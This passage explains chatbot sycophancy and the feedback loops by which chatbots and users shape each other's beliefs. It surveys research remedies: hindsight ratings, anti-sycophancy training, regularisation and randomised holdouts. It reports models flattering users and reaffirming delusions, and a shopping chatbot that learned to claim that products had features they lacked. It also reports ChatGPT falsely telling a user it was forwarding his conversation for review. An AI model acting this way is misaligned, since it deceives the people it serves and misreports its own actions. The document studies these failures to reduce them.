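Following a person's original preferences can also require a system to change the person. Carroll and colleagues adapt a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, though he would dislike the life once he had it. A system that served his ambition would push him into poetry and keep him there even though he was unhappy.

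They compare eight answers to the question of whose preferences count and find a problem with each.

| Preferences that count | Reason for choosing them | Objection |
|---|---|---|
| Those the person has at each moment | She is the one living through that moment | Changing her can pay off, as with Bob |
| Those she ends up with | People often judge better in hindsight | Manipulation counts as a success if it works |
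| Those she started with | The system seems to gain nothing by changing them | She can't outgrow them, and they may still require changing her |
| Those she would have had without the system | She can develop naturally | The system can't help her improve on that path, and harmful influence is still possible |
| Those of each moment, with any influence on preferences forbidden | The system can't manipulate her | It may be able to do almost nothing |
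| Those relevant to the next step only | The system ignores any later benefit from changing her | Some influence, such as clickbait, pays off in one step |
| One privileged set, such as what she would want if fully informed | It leaves out her mistakes and biases | Someone has to decide which set is right |
| All of them, so that no version of her is worse off than without the system | It harms none of her possible selves | Doing nothing may be the only option that qualifies |

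Ordinary training on human feedback is most like judging a chatbot by the preferences its user ends up with. Raters judge a reply after reading it, so training rewards replies that flatter or mislead them into approving.

The last answer in the table is Carroll and colleagues' own proposal. It allows a system to influence someone if all her possible selves would welcome the influence, as they might with a tutor. It allows no influence on Bob, because his two selves want opposite things.

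Perhaps no formula based on preferences alone can solve the problem. Carroll and colleagues describe Diana, who is tired and doesn't want her AI trainer to nudge her into exercise. Once she has exercised, she wants the trainer to nudge her even when she is tired. The numbers are exactly the same as Bob's, so a formula that uses only the numbers has to treat the two cases alike. Yet many people would approve of the nudge and object to the conspiracy theories.

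### Changed tastes and changed beliefs

Bob's case differs from Diana's partly because conspiracy theories make factual claims, which can be false. Diana's wish to exercise cannot be true or false, and neither can a liking for chatty replies. If users come to like long answers, no fact shows that their old preference was right and the new one is wrong. One can still object to how the change came about, or regret the loss of variety, but the users' later approval is a reasonable point in favour of the change.

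Later approval is no such defence for a change in factual belief. If the woman with doubts about the flu shot becomes convinced that it is dangerous, she may give high ratings to replies that agree, but both her earlier and later beliefs can be checked against the true rate of severe reactions. Carroll and colleagues suggest that one could score a system's actions as the person would if her beliefs were correct, which would remove the reward for deceiving her. They also think that a change of belief should generally not count as a change of preference.

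This works only if someone can establish the correct belief, which is easier for the rate of allergic reactions than for most political questions. It also requires separating beliefs from tastes, which a rating combines. When the woman taps the heart under a reply that took her side, she may believe it, enjoy its warmth, or both. Carroll and colleagues note that existing methods for learning preferences don't separate these causes. Asking her to rate the reply again after seeing good evidence would help, because if her rating changes, the first one must have depended partly on her belief. Few products could do this for more than a tiny sample of conversations.

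A change in taste can also lead to false beliefs later, although a taste is not itself true or false. In the earlier example of weighted ratings, retraining favoured corrections as long as users gave accuracy more weight than agreement. Suppose that months with an agreeable chatbot reverse those weights, because users get used to replies that don't contradict them. Even if no user's factual beliefs have changed yet, retraining would now favour agreeing with mistaken users, including those who never wanted the chatbot to do so.

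## Weakening the loop: changes to conversations, models and training data

A modest change to one link in a feedback loop can have a large effect after many rounds. In the worked example at the start, removing 90% of a user's error takes 9 rounds instead of 22 when the chatbot's mirroring is reduced from 0.8 to 0.5. Changes to the conversation are the easiest to make, and users can make some of them without the developer's help. Retraining a model affects everyone who uses it, and changing the training data also affects later versions. None of these remedies is complete, and in the simulations by Chandra and colleagues, some risk remained even when the chatbot could not invent facts or the user knew about flattery.

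### Telling the model not to agree

A standing instruction is easy to add and can work well on factual questions. *The Silicon Mirror* (2026) tested models on 437 questions designed to draw out false answers. Claude Sonnet 4 gave sycophantic answers to 9.6% of them. An instruction to be truthful reduced this to 2.1%, and the paper's more complex system reduced it to 1.4%. That is about 42, 9 and 6 answers, so the complex system prevented only about three more failures than the instruction did. With the complex system, a Gemini model's rate was still 14.2%, down from 46.0%.

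Instructions are less reliable when a model has to judge a dispute between the user and someone else. *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (2026) tried telling models not to be sycophantic, to ignore which party was the user, or to answer as if they didn't know. Qwen2.5-7B still sided overwhelmingly with the user. Most of the instructions slightly reduced GPT-4.1's bias, but telling it not to be sycophantic made it favour the other person. The paper's alternative, self-blinding, hides from the model which party is the user.

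### Taking the opinion out of the question

Users can do something similar by leaving their opinions out of their messages. The woman with doubts about the flu shot could replace "I think the flu shot is dangerous" with "How often does the flu shot cause severe reactions?"

Attributing the opinion to someone else would help less. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) gave four recent models multiple-choice questions that they could answer correctly, then added a claim favouring a wrong option. The models followed unsupported claims from a neutral third party, though less often than those from the user. They also behaved much the same whether the user or only a private grader would see the answer, so telling a model that it has nobody to please is unlikely to help much.

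Rewording works differently when the user has found good evidence. In *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026) gave four small open models evidence for the correct answer after the models had answered questions incorrectly. When the evidence came as a reference note, the models corrected between 54% and 64% of their mistakes on average. When the same text began with "I think", the rates were 7 to 15 percentage points lower. A user who has found a reliable article may therefore do better to paste it in than to present its contents as her own view.

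A neutrally worded question, such as "What are the risks of the flu shot?", can still be one-sided. Even a balanced question doesn't erase what the user already believes. In Leung and Urminsky's caffeine experiment, searching for both benefits and risks only slightly weakened the link between earlier and later beliefs. Rewording a question can also remove useful information, such as a patient's observation that her rash appeared within an hour of the injection.

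### Starting again, or recovering in the same chat

If a chatbot has already agreed with a false belief, its own earlier replies help sustain the loop. *Models Can Critique Delusions in Isolation but Revert to Affirming Them* (Luthra, 2026) tested this with simulated users. When told partway through a conversation to be honest, a model openly disagreed, but it went back to affirming the delusion within a few turns once the user returned to the original subject. It also reverted after assessing its own conduct. Yet the models correctly criticised the same claims when they were given them outside the conversation.

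The samples were small, and most interventions used only Claude Haiku 5.5. Luthra suspects that the model's earlier validating replies outweigh a brief correction, but did not test this. The explanation fits the estimates of Mehta and colleagues, in which a chatbot's delusional messages made it more likely to produce others later.

One remedy is to start a new chat, but stored memories can carry the user's belief into it, and the user will still hold that belief. Another, which Luthra's results suggest, is to give the latest claim to a second copy of the model that hasn't seen the conversation. Without that context, though, the copy may mistake a line from a novel for a delusion.

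Developers can also train models to recover within the same conversation. In December 2025, Anthropic had its newest models continue older conversations in which earlier versions might have been sycophantic. Claude Opus 4.5 changed course appropriately in 10% of cases, Sonnet 4.5 in 16.5% and Haiku 4.5 in 37%. These rates probably understate the models' ability to recover, because Anthropic had not selected conversations that needed correcting. Still, models can have trouble changing course even if they do well in conversations they handle from the start. In simulated conversations of that kind, the same models had scored 70% to 85% lower for sycophancy than Opus 4.1.

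### Training models to be less sycophantic

Early efforts to reduce sycophancy trained models on artificial examples. *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models* (2023) did this with models of up to 540 billion parameters, which became less likely to repeat a user's opinion or accept a wrong sum. The method worked best when the researchers removed examples containing claims the model couldn't classify as true or false. Such examples may teach a model only to ignore the user, because it can't determine whether she is right.

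More recent training uses patterns from real conversations. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) used an automatic grader to examine about 38,000 requests for advice. The grader found sycophancy in 9% of them overall and in 25% of those about relationships. The rate was 18% when users pushed back and 9% when they didn't.

Anthropic built fictional relationship problems around common kinds of pushback, such as criticising the chatbot's first assessment or giving it a lot of one-sided detail. During training, Claude wrote two replies to each problem, and another copy of Claude graded them against the company's written principles. The researchers then had the new model, Opus 4.7, continue real conversations in which earlier models had been sycophantic. On relationship advice, it was sycophantic half as often as Opus 4.6, and it also improved on other subjects. Anthropic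 does not attribute the whole improvement to the new training, since much else had changed between versions. The graders were also Claude models, so they might miss faults they share with the model they were grading.

Atwell and colleagues tried a different approach, which trains a model to be consistent with its own probability estimates. As in their tests of sycophancy, they used Bayes' rule to calculate the answer that those estimates imply. They then built two training methods on it:

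- *BayesSFT* takes the 600 answers that came closest to the calculated ones when the prompt contained no opinion. It trains the model to give those same answers when the prompt adds a third person's opinion or the user's.
- *BayesDPO* shows the model two possible answers and trains it to prefer the one closer to the calculated answer.

The researchers tested both on the small model Llama 3.2 1B. The table shows how far an opinion moved the model's answers, in log-odds. The last column gives the total shift when they asked each question five times and allowed the answers to vary.

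| Model | Shift for a third person's opinion | Extra shift if it is the user's | Total shift | Total, asked five times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | −0.04 | 1.16 | 1.16 | 0.51 |
| After BayesSFT | 0.66 | 0.12 | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| After BayesDPO | 0.29 | 0.41 | 0.70 | 0.34 |

BayesSFT removed about 90% of the extra deference to the user but made the model much more responsive to third parties. The total shift therefore fell by only a third, and in the five-answer test it rose. BayesDPO reduced the total shift in both tests. Both methods brought the model's answers significantly closer to the calculated ones. These results are promising, but they come from one very small model, and nobody has shown that they hold for a large chatbot in a long conversation.

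### When the user is right

A model that never gave in to its users would not be sycophantic, but it would also ignore them when they were right. In the earlier tests on moral stories, Claude Opus 5 hardly ever changed its answer and Sonnet 5 often did. In the experiments of Shapira, Cheng and Orgad, Opus 5 adopted a user's suggestion 21% of the time and Sonnet 5 did so 78% of the time. When the suggestion came from a source described as trustworthy, such as an expert or a textbook, the figures rose to 27% and 98%. In half the questions, the model's first answer was wrong and the suggestion was correct, so Opus 5 rejected many good corrections.

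A more capable model may have better reasons to keep its answer, which could explain some of this difference. The researchers therefore also compared each model with and without instructions against sycophancy. The instructions mentioned only the user, yet they also made models less willing to follow reliable sources. Across the frontier models tested, the reduction in sycophancy and the reduction in following reliable sources had a correlation of 0.87. In open models, disabling a tiny set of the weights that support sycophancy also weakened the response to reliable corrections. Sycophancy and responsiveness to reliable corrections seem to share some mechanisms.

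Training a model to resist pushback can also make it less likely to correct its mistakes. Ma and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B to keep correct answers when users objected without evidence. On a fact-checking task, the model gave in 33 percentage points less often, but it also corrected its own mistakes after seeing evidence about 50 points less often. Training on both skills together made it give in 26 points less often and correct its mistakes slightly more often.

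However, joint training improved both skills in only 9 of the 16 combinations of model and task. Training against sycophancy can also make a resistant model more sycophantic. Qwen3-8B, which had the worst results, gave in to only 17% of objections before training, but afterwards it gave in more often on three of the four tasks.

Whether a stubborn model is better overall depends on how often users' objections are correct. Suppose one model gives in to 50% of mistaken objections and 90% of correct ones, while a more stubborn model gives in to 10% of mistaken objections and 30% of correct ones. If 30 of every 100 objections are correct, the stubborn model ends up with 72 right answers and the flexible one with 62. If 50 are correct, the stubborn model ends up with 60 and the flexible one with 70. A low flip rate therefore doesn't show that a model is good at telling correct objections from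 mistaken ones.

### Ratings collected after the outcome

Developers can also change what training rewards. People usually rate a reply before they find out whether its advice was good, so a chatbot can earn high ratings by raising false hopes. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) delayed the rating until after the outcome.

Researchers trained chatbots to advise shoppers who couldn't see the products' features. A simulated customer talked to the chatbot, chose a product or bought nothing, and rated the service. When customers gave their ratings immediately, satisfaction rose during training, but their actual benefit fell below zero. The chatbot learned to say that televisions had features they lacked. In another method, called *hindsight simulation*, a language model simulated what happened after the purchase before the customer rated the chatbot.

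Simulated outcomes can be wrong, but their errors don't depend on what the chatbot told the customer. The chatbot therefore can't improve its rating by making the customer expect too much.

The researchers then tested the trained chatbots on 200 people. They scored benefit as −1 for buying a product that lacked the required feature, 0 for buying nothing, and up to 1 for buying a suitable product at the lowest price.

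| Feedback used in training | Rating after the chat (1 to 5) | Rating after the outcome | Average benefit | Regret rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate | 3.74 | 2.65 | −0.16 | 64% |
| Hindsight | 3.69 | 3.71 | 0.43 | 23% |

The ratings straight after the chat were almost the same, so a company that collected only those would have had no reason to prefer the honest chatbot. Some of the improvement carried over to other tasks. On an outside test of sycophancy, where lower is better, the original model scored 68.5%, the one trained on immediate ratings 70.0%, and the one trained with hindsight 66.7%. The difference was small compared with the one in the shop.

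Shopping suits this method because the buyer soon learns whether the television has the feature she needed. The outcome of medical advice is often less clear. Suppose one unvaccinated person in ten catches flu in a given winter. Nine in ten of the people a chatbot talked out of the shot would then have no reason to regret skipping it, and their hindsight ratings would reward the bad advice. Showing raters the outcomes for thousands of similar people would solve this, but only if someone has collected reliable data.

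### Penalties and data from outside the loop

Regularisation, a penalty on large predictions, can keep retraining from amplifying feedback. *Optimal Regularization for Performative Learning* (Cyffers, Mirrokni and Mondelli, 2026) calculates how large the penalty should be in ridge regression, a simple statistical method. The aim is to get the model that would be most accurate if people had not reacted to any model. With plentiful data, the best penalty is roughly proportional to the average strength of the feedback, so a developer who can estimate that strength can set the penalty before deployment.

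If feedback affects every feature equally and the features are uncorrelated, the right penalty can cancel its effect. If it affects some features more than others, a single penalty can only compensate on average. The two videos from the earlier example had stable watch times of 0.20 and 0.16 and feedback strengths of 0.5 and 0.7. Without a penalty, retraining ranked them in the wrong order. A penalty of 0.6, the average feedback strength, would bring the predictions to 0.182 and 0.178. This order is correct, but the predictions differ by only 0.004, while the stable watch times differ by 0.04.

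Cyffers and colleagues also find that when a model has more parameters than data points and the data contain little noise, the penalty should be larger if feedback on useful features is stronger, but smaller if feedback on misleading features is stronger. They checked their results on housing and law-school data, not on chatbots.

Chatbot training already includes a related penalty for moving too far from the original model. In the earlier example of raters with slight preferences, this penalty slowed the growth of agreement when most raters liked agreement, but it also slowed the desirable decline when most didn't.

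Unlike a penalty, reference data can change the direction of training. In the earlier example of users who slightly preferred agreement, the stable part of their ratings favoured agreeing with a mistaken user by 0.10, and feedback raised this to 0.33. Suppose the developer adds ratings from people who check the facts and score such agreement at −0.10. These numbers are also invented, and the results follow from the same equation.

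| Change to training | Predicted rating for agreeing with a mistaken user |
|---|---|
| None | 0.33 |
| Penalty of 0.7 | 0.10 |
| 20% reference ratings | 0.14 |
| 50% reference ratings | 0.00 |
| 80% reference ratings | −0.07 |

The penalty removes what the loop added to users' preference for agreement but leaves their original preference. Enough reference ratings make correction the better choice. Filtering out harmful conversations is a weaker substitute because borderline ones got through the filter in Williams and colleagues' simulation.

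Good reference data is hard to obtain, however. Text from before chatbots existed is free of their influence but doesn't cover later developments, such as new vaccines. Expert raters are expensive, and on political and moral questions someone has to decide who counts as an expert.

### Questions with no answer key

For some tasks, developers can avoid ratings. They can run a program the chatbot wrote to see whether it works, or check its answer to a sum against the correct one. The reward then doesn't depend on what the user believes.

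Such rewards help least where sycophancy seems to be most common. In Anthropic's study of personal advice, rates of sycophancy were highest for spirituality, at 38%, and relationships. Many questions in these areas, such as whether a woman should forgive her sister, have no answer key. Atwell and colleagues argue that sycophancy is probably most dangerous in areas such as moral reasoning and policy advice. Training on checkable tasks may not carry over to these areas. In one family of models in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, agreement with users' opinions increased most after this kind of training.

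Even factual conversations are only partly checkable. An automatic checker could catch an invented study about the flu shot, but it would approve a true story about one child's allergic reaction, because detecting the slant would require judging which facts the reply left out. In some cases, developers can avoid this problem by asking for a number. If the chatbot has to estimate severe reactions per million doses, they can compare its estimate with medical data, and it won't earn a reward for selecting frightening stories.

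Where no such number exists, developers need another standard. Atwell and colleagues use consistency with the model's own estimates, and Anthropic uses written principles. But a model can be consistent and still wrong, and the principles reflect the judgment of the people who wrote them.

### Measuring the feedback in a live product

Most of these remedies would be easier to apply if developers knew how strong the feedback was. Some warning signs are already easy to record. *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (Adler, 2025) analysed over a million words of conversation between ChatGPT and Allan Brooks, who came to believe that the fate of the world was in his hands. OpenAI's safety tools repeatedly flagged the chatbot's messages. When Brooks later tried to report what had happened, ChatGPT falsely claimed that it was sending the conversation to OpenAI for review.

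A count of flagged messages can identify a conversation that needs attention, but it can't measure the loop. For that, a developer would need to record several things:

- How much the reply changes when the user's opinion changes. The developer can measure this without involving users, by replaying their messages with the opposite opinion.
- How much the user's belief changes after the reply, which requires asking a sample of users before and after a chat.
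- How much of that change remains weeks later.
- How much users' questions and ratings change when the company releases a new version.

Replaying messages measures how much a user's beliefs influence the chatbot's replies. The other three quantities concern people, and estimates of them from ordinary logs can be wrong. Suppose that people who received agreeable replies about the flu shot are 12 percentage points more worried a month later than people who received balanced ones. If they had also been reading alarming news, which affected both their questions and their worries, they might have been 9 points more worried even without the chatbot. The chatbot's effect would then be only 3 points.

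A *randomised holdout* avoids this problem. The company assigns a small random group of users to a different version, such as one trained to agree less. Because the assignment is random, alarming news should affect both groups equally, and any lasting difference in belief comes from the chatbot. If the effect were as small as the one in Velez and colleagues' covert campaign, then by standard formulas about 13,600 people per group, a tiny share of a major chatbot's users, should give an 80% chance of detecting it.

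A holdout can also improve estimates of the retraining loop. In Hardt's example, the predictions rose by 0.14 and then by 0.098, and the ratio of the second rise to the first gave a feedback strength of 0.7. If an unrelated event had added 0.05 to the second rise, the ratio would have been 1.06, and the developer might have wrongly concluded that the feedback was growing out of control. A group kept on the original version throughout would show the same extra 0.05, and the developer could subtract it.

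This method has its own limits. People in the holdout talk to people outside it and read what they publish, which makes the two groups more alike and hides part of the effect. Keeping people on an old version for months denies them improvements, including safety fixes. Measuring beliefs also requires asking people about them, which some would consider intrusive. Anthropic acknowledges that it can't tell from transcripts whether Claude changed anyone's mind or who people would have asked otherwise, and proposes interviewing users afterwards.

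### What a less agreeable chatbot would cost

People often like agreeable chatbots, so a company that reduces sycophancy may lose users to a competitor that doesn't. Anthropic's figures on recovery show this trade-off. Haiku 4.5 recovered best because its training had emphasised pushback. Anthropic found that this could feel excessive, so it reduced the pushback in Opus 4.5, which recovered least often.

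Users also have good reasons to want support. Some told Claude they were asking it for advice because they couldn't reach or afford a professional. If a chatbot answers every worry with an objection, they may stop asking, and they may have no better source of help.

But a chatbot can be supportive without agreeing about the facts. In Rathje and colleagues' experiment, one-sided facts changed beliefs more than validation did, so a chatbot could sympathise with the woman's fear of the flu shot and still give her the true rate of severe reactions. Anthropic credits part of its newer models' improvement in long conversations about suicide and self-harm to their ability to acknowledge a belief without reinforcing it.

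Personalisation can also help a chatbot be honest. One user asked Claude whether some text messages seemed anxious and clingy. Sonnet 4.6 changed its answer when the user objected, while Opus 4.7 replied that the messages were not clingy but that the user had described anxious thoughts throughout the conversation. A fresh chat would have protected Opus 4.7 from earlier pressure but removed the evidence for its answer.
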